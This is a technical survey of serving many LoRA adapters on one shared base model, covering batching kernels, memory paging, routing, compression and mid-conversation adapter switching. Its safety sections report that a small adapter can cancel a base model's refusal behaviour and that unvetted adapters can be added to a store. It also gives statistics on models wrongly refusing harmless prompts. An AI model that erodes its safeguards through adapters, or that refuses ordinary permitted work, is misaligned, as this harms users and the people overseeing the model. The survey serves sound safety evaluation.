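# Serving many LoRA adapters on one base model: efficiency, switching, composition and safety

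## How a LoRA adapter changes a model, and where safety behaviour sits

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes how a large neural network behaves by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, while leaving the network's own weights unchanged. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method at Microsoft to solve a storage problem. Each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, took up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred customised versions would need 35 terabytes. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes LoRA as the de facto standard for fine-tuning with few trainable weights. An operator, meaning whoever runs the model for its users, can now keep one copy of the model on a server, load many adapters beside it and pick an adapter for each request.

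The base model is the copy that all the adapters share. In adapter serving, it is normally a model whose developer has already trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, though elsewhere the term often means a model that has only been pretrained to continue text. Adding an adapter produces a variant that may lose the base model's refusals.

### The update

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers that might be 4,096 long in a mid-sized model. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix turns one such vector into another. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the input, and one row of the matrix holds the weights. The matrix therefore determines which input patterns produce which output patterns. Each block of GPT-3 has four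 weight matrices in the attention mechanism, which relates words to one another, and two in the layers that follow it. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in all of these matrices.

LoRA leaves a matrix alone and adds a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W$ is the frozen $d \times k$ matrix, and $W'$ is the matrix that the variant effectively uses. $A$ is $r \times k$ and $B$ is $d \times r$, so their product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$. The number $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. *LoRA Without Regret*, a comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, sets $\alpha$ to 32, in line with common practice. Dividing by $r$ keeps the best learning rate roughly the same across ranks. The whole correction, $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, is called $\Delta W$.

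At rank 16, $A$ reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and $B$ expands those 16 back to 4,096. The correction can therefore respond to at most 16 independent patterns in the input, however much data it was trained on. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the variant is identical to the base model when training begins, and every later difference comes from training.

$A$ and $B$ each hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072 parameters. $W$ has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million. The adapter is therefore 0.8% of the size of $W$, and doubling the rank would double the adapter's size. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only two kinds of attention matrix, which reduced the file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

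The evidence suggests that an adapter can make a large difference to a model despite its small size. Thinking Machines trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 on open-weight Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In some settings, large batches (many training examples per update) also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank, though both methods did best with small batches. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. These experiments measured prediction error and mathematical reward, not safety, but they give an operator little reason to think that an adapter absorbs less from ordinary fine-tuning data than a model would through full fine-tuning.

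### Merged or unmerged, switched or combined

An engineer can apply the correction in two ways. One is to merge it, which means computing $W + \Delta W$ once and storing the result. The variant then runs exactly as fast as the base model. To switch tasks, the engineer subtracts one adapter's $\Delta W$ and adds another's. But the stored weights now belong to a single variant, so the server can no longer process requests for different variants together, as *EpiLoRA* (2026) points out.

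With an unmerged adapter, the server leaves $W$ unchanged. For an input $x$, it computes $Wx$ and the requested adapter's $\Delta W x$ separately, then adds them. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how current systems do this for a whole batch of requests, each with its own adapter, which lets many variants share one base model. *EpiLoRA* reports that the extra computation for a single rank-64 adapter added 16% to the response time of Qwen3-8B for one request at a time. The increase was 26% when the base weights were in an 8-bit format and 43% in a 4-bit one, presumably because the base computation got faster and the adapter's did not.

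Merged and unmerged adapters are mathematically equivalent, but a merged adapter can lose part of its effect to rounding. Models store weights in 16-bit formats with only two or three significant digits, and in the most common of these, 1 plus 0.001 rounds to 1. The appendix of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares merged and unmerged versions of the same adapters on 3,406 test prompts. Most of the differences were small, but merging noticeably weakened the adapters from one training method, whose updates were small and spread out, and the researchers switched to unmerged adapters for nearly all their results. An operator who tests a merged copy and then serves the adapter unmerged is serving a very slightly different model from the one tested.

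Switching changes which adapter is active, either between requests or partway through a conversation, so at any moment the model is still $W$ plus one correction. Composition applies two or more adapters to the same request, so the model computes with something like $W + c_1\Delta W_1 + c_2\Delta W_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how much each adapter counts. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) distinguishes adding the adapters' outputs from fusing their updates into one. Both give the same result when the weightings are the same, but the method adds outputs because fusing the updates again at every step would be slow. Composition matters for safety because no training run produced the combined model, and each part may have passed a test that nobody has run on the combination.

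### Where safety behaviour can sit

Safety behaviour can sit in the base model's weights, in the adapter, or in a guardrail model outside both.

The base model's weights are where its developer's refusal training ends up. Since LoRA never alters those weights, one might expect the refusals to survive. Apple (2024), which runs swappable adapters on its phones, puts a version of this thought in its own account: the base parameters stay unchanged, and that preserves the model's general knowledge. About the stored weights this is correct. But the variant does not compute with the stored weights alone. For any input,

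$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

and nothing in the method stops the second term from working against the first. Suppose that $W$ responds to some pattern in the input by pushing the output 0.3 units in a certain direction, and that later layers rely on that push. If $\Delta W$ pushes 0.3 units the other way for the same pattern, the later layers receive nothing, even though $W$ is intact on the disk.

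A LoRA update can be small overall yet much stronger than the base weights in the directions where it acts. Hu and colleagues measured this in one attention matrix of GPT-3. The overall size of $W$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was 61.95, and the size of a rank-4 update was 6.91, about a ninth as much. But along the few directions in which the update acted, $W$ had a strength of only 0.32, so the update was about 21.5 times as strong there. This was one matrix in one model, trained for an ordinary task, and Hu and colleagues read the result as amplification of features that the base model had learned but not emphasised. An update can suppress features in the same way, and refusal training seems to be brittle enough for a small update to disturb it.

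Freezing does guarantee that the change is reversible. Take an unmerged adapter away and the base model is back, refusals included.

Safety behaviour can also come from an adapter. *SafeGene* (2026) stores it in a reusable adapter that developers can apply to fine-tuned models. Across five model families, ordinary fine-tuning had raised the average share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 32.21% to 39.91%. The safety adapter lowered that share in every family and left accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks almost unchanged. This protection works only while the server applies the adapter, so it depends on configuration as well as training.

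Guardrail models are separate classifiers that check the main model's inputs or outputs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, has versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the smaller one is small enough to run on every request. An adapter on the main model cannot weaken such a classifier, because the classifier has its own weights. But HaloGuard checks only the incoming prompt, so it cannot catch a variant that gives a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. Catching that requires checking outputs too, and Apple describes scanning both inputs and outputs. The International AI Safety Report (2025) calls the use of several layers defence in depth. Several layers are useful because each one lets some attacks through. In tests, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time.

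### Measuring it

Researchers usually test whether a variant is still safe by sending it a fixed set of harmful prompts. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that receives a harmful answer, as scored by a classifier, another language model or a person. Despite its name, this rate is often measured with plain harmful requests rather than attacks.

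The two rates may not add up to 100%, since a model can reply to a harmful request with a warning or with harmless general information. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) scored LoRA variants of four small Llama and Qwen models both ways. After training on general instructions, the variants complied with harmful requests more often than they gave harmful answers. In the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

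A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so a third measure is needed, the rate of wrongful refusal on harmless prompts. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, give the example of Llama 2 declining to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) because it could not help to harm any living being. Across the 21 models they audited, wrongful refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) shows that a low attack success rate can hide frequent wrongful refusal. Two training methods with comparable scores on harmful prompts refused 66% and 99% of a set of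 harmless but alarming-looking prompts, compared with 53% for the base model.

The measured attack success rate also depends on the evaluator. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical model outputs to eight automated evaluators. On the same 520 answers from Llama-3-8B, a classifier from the HarmBench test suite found an attack success rate of 1.9%, OpenAI's moderation tool found 7.7%, and a human annotator found 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier missed fake news and fake reviews, while the moderation tool, which saw the answers without the questions, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. On Llama-2, the HarmBench classifier found 4.4% and the moderation tool 3.5%, so the two disagreed about which model was safer. The scoring threshold also matters. With a single judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and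 above counted as harmful, and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) goes further and concludes, from 6,642 human labels, that automated judges do only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. This probably understates how well judges do in everyday use, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Its point that a judge can work well on one model's writing style and fail on another's still applies directly to adapters. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at RAND found that changes in formatting, wording and length could alter a judge's verdict, and fine-tuning routinely changes all three.

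In an extreme case, Qwen models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues had trained on multiple-choice science questions often replied to safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these letters as unsafe. The most accurate 4-billion-parameter variant scored 49% harmful, compared with 27% for the base model, but this is poor evidence that it had become more dangerous. The choice of prompts also affected the results. A Llama-3.1-8B variant trained on school mathematics scored as safer than its base model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

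Attack success rates from different studies are therefore not on a common scale, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues at length. More can be learned from comparing a variant with its own base model, using the same prompts and the same judge. *DataRx* (2026) writes this as a gap:

$$\Delta ASR = ASR_{FT} - ASR_{Base}$$

where $ASR_{FT}$ is the attack success rate of the fine-tuned variant. In the *SafeGene* averages the gap was 7.7 percentage points. Subtraction removes some of a judge's bias, though not the part that comes from the variant's change of style.

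An operator often knows something about $ASR_{Base}$, because the base model's developer has tested it, but nothing about $ASR_{FT}$. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk, because organisations take fine-tuned models from public hubs and may not repeat the original developer's safety training. If the gap between the two rates were always close to zero, one good test of the base model would cover every adapter loaded onto it. If the gap depends on the adapter, an operator with a hundred adapters has a hundred models to test, plus another 4,950 if any two adapters can run together.

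## S-LoRA and its successors: serving many adapters from one copy of the model

$N$ complete variants of an $M$-gigabyte model take up $NM$ gigabytes. If the variants instead share one base model and each adds an adapter of $a$ gigabytes, the total is only $M + Na$.

An 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up 16 GB. According to *InfiniLoRA*, a rank-64 adapter for Llama 3 8B takes up 0.21 GB. A thousand complete copies of the model would need 16,000 GB, enough to fill 200 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. One base model with a thousand of these adapters needs 16 + 210 = 226 GB, about 71 times less. Rank-16 adapters would reduce the total to about 69 GB.

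Even 69 GB is a tight fit on an 80 GB GPU, because the server also keeps its KV cache there, which holds intermediate results (keys and values) for text the model has already processed. In Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 0.16 GB per 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a hundred conversations of that length need 16 GB. A server with a thousand adapters therefore has to keep most of them outside GPU memory and fetch them when requests arrive.

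### One batch, many adapters

Sharing a base model also saves time. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU reads all the model's weights from memory. This reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so a GPU can process many requests together in little more time than it needs for one, as long as they all use the same weights. Engineers call this batching. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found in *Punica* that going from 1 request to 32 lengthened each generation step from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts, producing 27 times as many tokens per second. For longer texts, the step went from 17 to 34 milliseconds, a 16-fold gain.

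Merged copies lose most of this gain, but unmerged adapters keep it, because all the requests still have $W$ in common.

Suppose that a batch holds four requests. Two name a medical adapter, one names a legal adapter and one names a translation adapter. At each adapted layer, request $i$ arrives with an input vector $x_i$, and the server has to compute

$$y_i = Wx_i + \frac{\alpha}{r}B_iA_ix_i$$

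where $A_i$ and $B_i$ belong to whichever adapter the request named. The GPU puts the four input vectors side by side and multiplies them all by $W$ in one operation, reading $W$ once. This is the expensive part. The GPU then finds each request's own $A_i$ and $B_i$ and computes the correction, which for a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes less than 1% as many multiplications. It adds the two results and moves on to the next layer.

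The correction takes little arithmetic but is hard to compute quickly. GPUs are good at large, regular operations, while this work consists of many small ones on matrices scattered around memory. Looping over the adapters one by one leaves most of the GPU idle. Copying all the required matrices into one block before multiplying means the GPU spends its time writing the copies and reading them back.

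Punica avoids both problems with a GPU program, or kernel, called Segmented Gather Matrix-Vector Multiplication (SGMV). Before each generation step, the server sorts the batch by adapter and records where each adapter's group begins and ends, and it reuses this record for every layer. The kernel then runs twice, first to multiply by the $A$ matrices, which shrinks each vector from 4,096 numbers to 16, and then to multiply by the $B$ matrices, which expands it again. Each group goes to its own set of processors on the GPU, which read the adapter from wherever it is stored. In the example, the GPU reads the medical adapter once for both medical requests.

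The shrinking step outputs only 16 numbers, too few to divide among many processors, so the kernel divides the 4,096 inputs instead and adds up the partial sums at the end. If every request uses a different adapter, the requests can't share reads of adapter weights. Speed then depends on how fast the GPU can read its memory, and the kernel has a separate mode for that case.

Chen and colleagues timed the operation on an Nvidia A100 GPU. One request took about 42 microseconds. Sixty-four requests for 64 different adapters took 75 microseconds at rank 16 and 118 at rank 64. When requests shared adapters, the time hardly rose. A whole layer of the model took almost the same time whether the requests used one adapter or many, because $Wx$ and the attention calculation took up most of it.

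Punica sends each new request to the busiest GPU that still has room, regardless of which adapter the request needs, so that lightly used GPUs empty out and the operator can release them. If the adapter is not yet on that GPU, the server copies it from main memory. The copy takes about 2 milliseconds and a generation step takes about 30, so the other requests continue and the new one joins at the next step. When a GPU runs out of room for the KV cache, Punica moves its newest request to another GPU, which rebuilds that request's cache by processing the text again.

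### S-LoRA's use of memory

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) addressed the same problem as Punica at the same time and adapted some of Punica's early kernels. Its own contribution was mostly to how a server manages memory.

S-LoRA keeps every adapter in the server's main memory, which is usually much larger than the GPU's, and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs, so only main memory limits how many adapters the server can offer. While one batch runs, the server looks through the waiting requests and starts copying the adapters that the next batch will use.

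This copying can fragment the GPU's memory. Adapters of different ranks come and go, and each conversation's KV cache grows with every token and disappears when the conversation ends. Eventually the free space consists of gaps too small to use. S-LoRA addresses this with unified paging, which stores adapters and KV caches in pages of the same size. This works because the two share a dimension. In the Llama models that Sheng and colleagues used, the cached keys for $S$ tokens at one layer form an $S \times H$ grid, where $H$ is the length of the model's vectors, and an adapter matrix of rank $R$ is an $R \times H$ grid. The server therefore divides its memory into pages of $H$ numbers. A rank-16 matrix takes 16 pages, and one layer's keys for a 500-token prompt take 500. The pages need not be next to each other, and space freed by an adapter can be reused for a KV cache.

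When a model is too large for one GPU, engineers usually split every weight matrix across several GPUs, which exchange partial results at each layer. S-LoRA splits the adapters in a matching pattern, and the GPUs exchange the adapters' results while these are still short vectors of length $r$, the adapter's rank. By Sheng and colleagues' formulas for the attention layers, the adapters increase the base model's communication by a fraction $5r/(2H)$, where $H$ is the length of the model's hidden vectors. For $r = 16$ and $H = 4{,}096$, that is about 1%.

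### What the 2023 tests showed

Chen and colleagues tested Punica with Llama 2 models and rank-16 adapters, using prompt and answer lengths from real chatbot conversations. On one A100, Punica generated about 1,044 tokens per second with the 7-billion-parameter model, regardless of how requests were spread among adapters. They reported 12 times the throughput of existing systems. Those systems could batch only requests for the same adapter, so with many adapters they ran one to three requests at a time, while Punica ran 32. When every request used the same model, vLLM, a widely used serving system, was slightly faster at 1,140 tokens per second, but it was running the base model without an adapter.

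Sheng and colleagues compared S-LoRA with two other ways of serving adapters on an 80 GB A100. One ran a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter in vLLM. The other used PEFT, a fine-tuning library from the company Hugging Face, and switched adapters between batches. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with rank-8 adapters, in requests per second:

| Adapters | S-LoRA | Merged copies in vLLM | Switching with PEFT |
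|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | out of memory | not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory | not tested |

S-LoRA was about four times as fast as the merged copies and about 30 times as fast as PEFT, but neither alternative was built to serve many adapters, so the change in S-LoRA's own throughput is more informative. It fell by about 5% when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000. A batch can never use more adapters than it has requests, so beyond a certain point extra adapters just sit in main memory.

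The traffic was artificial, with request rates that followed a power law, so a few adapters got most of the requests. Sheng and colleagues also replayed real traffic from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and found a similar pattern. That traffic involved only about 26 models, which stood in for adapters.

These comparisons are now out of date because the systems that did worse have since adopted the methods that outperformed them. vLLM has adopted Punica's kernels, and researchers now use S-LoRA's design as the baseline to improve on.

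### How a request names its adapter

SGLang is an open-source server that uses techniques from both Punica and S-LoRA. According to its *LoRA Serving* documentation, the operator starts the server with a list of adapter names and file locations, and users choose an adapter by giving its name with each input in a request. In the June 2025 version, a batch could use up to eight adapters by default, and the documentation advises a lower limit when memory is scarce.

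NVIDIA's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* describes a fuller arrangement for its NIM servers. The operator puts each adapter in its own folder inside the adapter store directory, and the folder's name becomes the adapter's name. A client requests an adapter by giving that name as the model. The server loads the adapter from the store into main memory and from there onto the GPU. When main memory fills up, the server drops the least recently used adapter. If the adapters in active requests outnumber the slots in main memory, the server returns an error.

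The store can hold any number of adapters. By default the server reads it only at startup, but an operator can set the server to check for new adapters every few seconds. Anyone who can write to the directory can then add a variant to the service.

NVIDIA tells operators to use only adapters trained on the base model they are serving. This ensures that the matrices fit, but not that the adapted model still refuses harmful requests. Speed tests would not reveal an unsafe adapter either, because the values in an adapter don't affect speed. Chen and colleagues filled their test adapters with random numbers for this reason.

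### Mixed ranks slow everyone down

Punica's simple routing relies on all adapters needing about the same resources to run. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, showed that this assumption fails when ranks differ widely. They served rank-8 and rank-128 adapters together on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the time to the first token of each answer. For the rank-8 requests, the 95th percentile of that time (the value that 95% of requests stay below) was 84% higher than on a server handling the same amount of traffic, all of it rank-8.

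They trace this to the kernels. Punica's kernel pads every request to the largest rank in the batch. S-LoRA's kernel avoids some of this padding, but the largest rank still determines how it schedules the work and lays out memory. A large adapter therefore slows requests for smaller ones in the same batch, and in a shared service it may belong to a different customer.

Jaiswal and colleagues also had a week of production data, which is rare in this literature. The data covered 22 to 29 October 2025 and came from an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in service. For one model in one region, the five most popular adapters received over 70% of requests, and each of the others received far less than 1%. Demand for one popular adapter followed a daily cycle, while demand for another was steady until a surge near the end of the week.

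Copying every adapter to every server would make routing easy but use a lot of memory. By one estimate, an adapter for a 200-billion-parameter model might take up 2 GB, so five hundred would take up a terabyte on each server.

LoRAServe decides which servers should hold which adapters and revises the decision at regular intervals. It first predicts how many tokens per second each adapter will need, then divides this by the number that one server can handle at the adapter's rank without responding too slowly. Suppose a server can handle 10,000 tokens per second at rank 8 but only 5,000 at rank 128. Then 10,000 tokens per second of traffic needs one server if it is all rank 8, and two if it is all rank 128. LoRAServe uses these results to give each rank its share of servers, and packs adapters of the same rank together. It puts any leftover adapters on servers that already handle higher ranks,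 where they reduce performance least.

The result is a routing table, which might send 70% of an adapter's requests to server 1 and 30% to server 2. If server 1 does not have the adapter when the first request arrives, it fetches a copy from server 2 over a fast network link and keeps it. Because every adapter is always on at least one server, no server has to store them all.

To test this, Jaiswal and colleagues took 250,138 production requests to five adapters, relabelled them as if they had gone to 50, 100 or 200, and replayed them on four servers with A100 GPUs. LoRAServe handled up to twice as many requests as S-LoRA with adapters placed at random, which resembles what the company was doing. It also cut the time to the first token by up to a factor of nine, though differences that large arise when the other system is overloaded and its queue keeps growing. Toppings, a recent system that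 copies every adapter to every server and balances the load request by request, was a more demanding comparison. LoRAServe's gain over it was up to 20%, and it needed as little as a sixteenth of the space for adapters on each server.

### Adapters compete with the KV cache

An adapter on the GPU takes up memory that the KV cache could use. Shi, Zhang and colleagues found in *ELORA* that vLLM divided this memory poorly because it gave adapters a fixed share, 20% in their tests, and left the rest to the KV cache. In one half-hour test with 50 translation adapters, the KV cache ran out of space for about nine minutes while two-fifths of the adapters' share was empty. Later, as requests for more adapters came in, the adapters' share filled up instead. Each time, the wait for the first token rose to several seconds.

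Servers also wasted GPU memory on KV caches they could not use. They keep the cache of earlier conversation turns so that they need not process the same text again. An adapter normally changes the keys and values, so each adapter needs its own cache unless the adapters are designed to share one. If the server removes an adapter from the GPU but leaves its cache there, the cache is useless until the adapter returns. On average, 42.4% of vLLM's KV cache was in this state.

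ELORA puts adapters and cached text in one pool and organises them as a tree. Each adapter is a branch, and the text processed with it hangs below in order. The server may remove only the outermost pieces, so an adapter never leaves before its text does. To decide what to remove, ELORA scores each piece by how long it would take to reload, how often requests use it and how recently they last did. It also estimates how many adapters the GPU ought to hold:

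$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - (1 - p_i)^{b}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that a request needs adapter $i$, and $b$ is the number of requests in a batch. Each term is the chance that at least one request in the batch needs that adapter. With 50 equally popular adapters and 32 requests, $L$ is about 24, so roughly half the adapters should be on the GPU. If a few adapters get most of the traffic, $L$ is lower. ELORA favours keeping adapters when fewer than $L$ are loaded.

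Shi and colleagues tested ELORA on Nvidia H800 GPUs with Llama models of 8, 34 and 70 billion parameters, and with 20, 50 or 100 adapters of rank 32 or 64. The average wait for the first token was 45.7% shorter than with vLLM and 43.3% shorter than with S-LoRA, which shares its memory flexibly but discards the text of earlier turns. Even with the best fixed memory split they found by trial and error, vLLM's wait was 38.7% longer than ELORA's, so a badly chosen split explained only part of the difference.

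They also tested 1,000 and 2,000 adapters and found that the gains held up, but they remarked that real services have only tens. Production data from Jaiswal and colleagues shows that at least one large company has more.

Memory is tightest with mixture-of-experts models, which replace some layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. An adapter for such a model may need a pair of matrices for every expert. *InfiniLoRA* calculates that a rank-64 adapter for Qwen3 30B A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, takes up 6.18 GB, about a tenth of the model's size. An operator could fit 474 adapters for Llama 3 8B in 100 GB of memory, but only 16 for the Qwen model. A request has to wait if its adapter is not on the GPU and every adapter slot is in use. In a test with 256 adapters for Mixtral 8x7B, the 95th-percentile wait rose to hundreds of seconds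 when only a small share of the adapters fitted.

InfiniLoRA moves the adapters to separate GPUs, which act as an adapter server. At each expert layer, the GPUs that run the base model send their input vectors over the network to this server. They compute the base model's part while the server computes the adapters' corrections, and then add the two. An operator can therefore add capacity for more adapters without running more copies of the base model.

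The test used up to 16 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, five mixture-of-experts models and 512 adapters. With the same total number of GPUs as S-LoRA, InfiniLoRA could accept 3.05 times as many requests on average while meeting strict limits on delay. Throughput rose by only 7.3%, so the benefit was mainly shorter queues rather than more text per GPU. In one test, moving the adapters alone lengthened the 95th-percentile wait from 0.78 to 0.99 seconds because of the network traffic. InfiniLoRA did better only after the engineers overlapped communication with computation and sped up loading. The system so far supports adapters on expert layers but not on attention, and if a GPU fails, the part of the service that depends on it must be restarted or reconfigured.

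### Compressing a thousand adapters

Instead of finding room for the adapters, an operator can make them smaller. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Compress then Serve*, exploit the fact that adapters for the same base model have something in common. They approximate each adapter's update as

$$B_iA_i \approx U\Sigma_iV^\top$$

where all the adapters share $U$ and $V$, and only the small square matrix $\Sigma_i$ belongs to adapter $i$. The shared matrices stay on the GPU. With a shared rank of 16, $\Sigma_i$ has 256 numbers, compared with 131,072 for an ordinary rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

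The method finds $U$, $V$ and the $\Sigma_i$ by minimising the total squared difference between the original updates and their approximations. The more similar the adapters are, the smaller this difference can be. If $n$ adapters of equal size had nothing in common, a shared basis of rank $r$ could preserve at most $r^2/n$ of their total squared size. For a thousand adapters and rank 16, that is about a quarter. The real adapters were more alike than random matrices, but a thousand were still too varied for one small basis. The method therefore groups large collections into clusters of similar adapters and gives each cluster its own $U$ and $V$.

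The configuration for 1,024 adapters uses 25 clusters at rank 16. By the paper's formula, this takes about 3.5 million parameters per weight matrix, compared with 134 million without compression. All 1,024 compressed adapters therefore fit in the space of about 27 uncompressed ones.

To test whether compression reduced quality, Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues trained 1,000 rank-16 adapters on Mistral-7B-Instruct, each for a different language task, and compared their answers before and after compression on ten of the tasks. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Training had raised the average score across the 1,000 tasks from about 21 to 68, so compression could have caused a large drop. The compressed adapters kept at least 99% of their performance as long as the relative error in the updates stayed below 0.6.

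They measured speed separately, with random adapters, lines from Shakespeare's sonnets as input and ten generated tokens per request. They used an 80 GB H100 but only 40% of its memory, to imitate cheaper hardware. With over a thousand adapters, the compressed version handled 1.6 times as many requests as vLLM in the same memory, and 80% as many as a server with a single merged adapter. They assigned adapters to requests at random, which forces vLLM to swap adapters constantly. If five adapters received 70% of the traffic, as in the data from Jaiswal and colleagues, vLLM would swap less and the advantage would probably shrink.

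Compression changes an adapter's weights, which could affect safety, whereas paging, routing and caching change only where the adapter is and how soon it runs. An error of 0.6 with hardly any loss in task performance suggests that much of a typical update is unnecessary for the task. The tests covered only task performance, so the discarded part's effect on the model's refusals is unknown, and removing it could make the variant safer or less safe.

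Compression can also change a variant after it has passed its tests. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues suggest serving new adapters uncompressed at first, while a background job periodically recompresses the whole collection and swaps in the results. Adding one customer's adapter could therefore change another customer's variant. In a preliminary check, the researchers found that an adapter compressed alongside another did not get better at the other's task, which is some reassurance about leaks between customers. An operator who relies on safety tests would still have to repeat them after each compression.

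### When sharing does not pay

Sharing a base model saves memory from the second adapter onwards, but it does not always save time.

Merging is better with a single adapter. Sheng and colleagues compared S-LoRA with a version that merged one adapter at a time into the base model and switched when too many requests for other adapters were waiting. The merged version was faster with one adapter but slower with more than two, because the GPU was idle during switches. Separate merged copies are also reasonable for very few variants. With two adapters on a 13-billion-parameter model, S-LoRA handled 4.49 requests per second and two merged copies in vLLM handled 3.83, a much smaller gap than with five adapters on the smaller model.

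Even a service with many adapters may receive most of its requests for one or two of them. Serving a popular adapter unmerged requires extra computation on each request that merging would avoid, with no benefit if the adapter has enough traffic to fill a server by itself. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest merging the five most popular adapters in their data into separate copies of the base model on dedicated servers. The shared servers would then handle the remaining 27.6% of requests, spread over adapters that each get too little traffic to keep a GPU busy.

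Large ranks reduce the savings in both memory and speed. If 32 requests use 32 different rank-64 adapters, the GPU has to read 16.8 million adapter weights for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, as many as there are in $W$. At rank 16 it would read a quarter as many. Large ranks also slow prompt processing. In tests by Jaiswal and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Llama model took 2.7 times as long to process a 2,000-token prompt with a rank-128 adapter as with a rank-8 one, even with no other requests running. Operators can often use low ranks instead, since Thinking Machines found that they lose little performance when the training dataset is small.

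## Changing the adapter during a conversation: Activated LoRA and LoRazor

An operator may want several adapters in one conversation. The base model might answer a question, one adapter might then check the answer for errors, and a second might rate how certain the answer is. Loading each adapter takes milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from processing the whole conversation again, which the server has to do because an ordinary adapter cannot use the KV cache the base model has built up.

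### Why an ordinary adapter needs its own cache

For each token, an attention layer multiplies an input vector $x$ by two weight matrices to get a key, $W_Kx$, and a value, $W_Vx$. The server stores both for later tokens to use, since they stay the same as the text grows. An adapter on $W_K$ changes the key to $(W_K + \Delta W_K)x$, so a key stored without the adapter is wrong. Adapters on other matrices also make the stored keys and values in later layers wrong, because they change a layer's output, which is the next layer's $x$.

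Suppose the base model has a 10,000-token conversation in its cache, and the operator runs three ordinary adapters on it in turn. Each gets a 4-token instruction and writes a 16-token verdict, which stays in the conversation. The first adapter has to process 10,004 tokens before it can write anything, the second 10,024 and the third 10,044, for a total of 30,072. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured 149.6 milliseconds for 2,119 uncached tokens with Qwen2.5-7B on an A100 GPU. At that rate, each switch takes about 0.7 seconds. The server also keeps four caches of the conversation in memory, one for the base model and one for each adapter.

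Some designs avoid part of this work by restricting the adapter or accepting an approximation. *LiveLoRA* (2026) puts adapters only in the model's last block, so the cache for every earlier block stays valid when the adapter changes. *LRAgent* (2026) lets all adapters share the base model's cache and stores each adapter's own contribution separately in compressed form. This relies on different adapters producing very similar caches for the same text.

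### Activated LoRA starts the adapter late

Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, found a way to reuse the cache exactly while still adapting every layer. Their method, developed at IBM Research, applies the adapter only from a chosen token $t$ onwards. The key for token $i$ is

$$k_i = \begin{cases} W_Kx_i & \text{if } i < t \\ (W_K + \Delta W_K)x_i & \text{if } i \geq t \end{cases}$$

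and values follow the same rule, as do queries, the vectors with which each token searches the earlier keys. These models only look backwards, so nothing from $t$ onwards can affect earlier tokens. In the first layer, everything before $t$ therefore matches the base model. The next layer then receives the same inputs, so it matches too, and so on to the top. *Glance* (2026) confirmed this on a small Qwen3.5 model: the stored state was identical to the base model's, bit for bit, whereas an adapter that was active throughout changed it by up to 8.18.

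In the example, the first adapter now processes only its 4 instruction tokens. The second processes 24, because the first adapter's 20 tokens have adapted keys and values that no other model can use. The third also processes 24, so the total is 52 tokens instead of 30,072.

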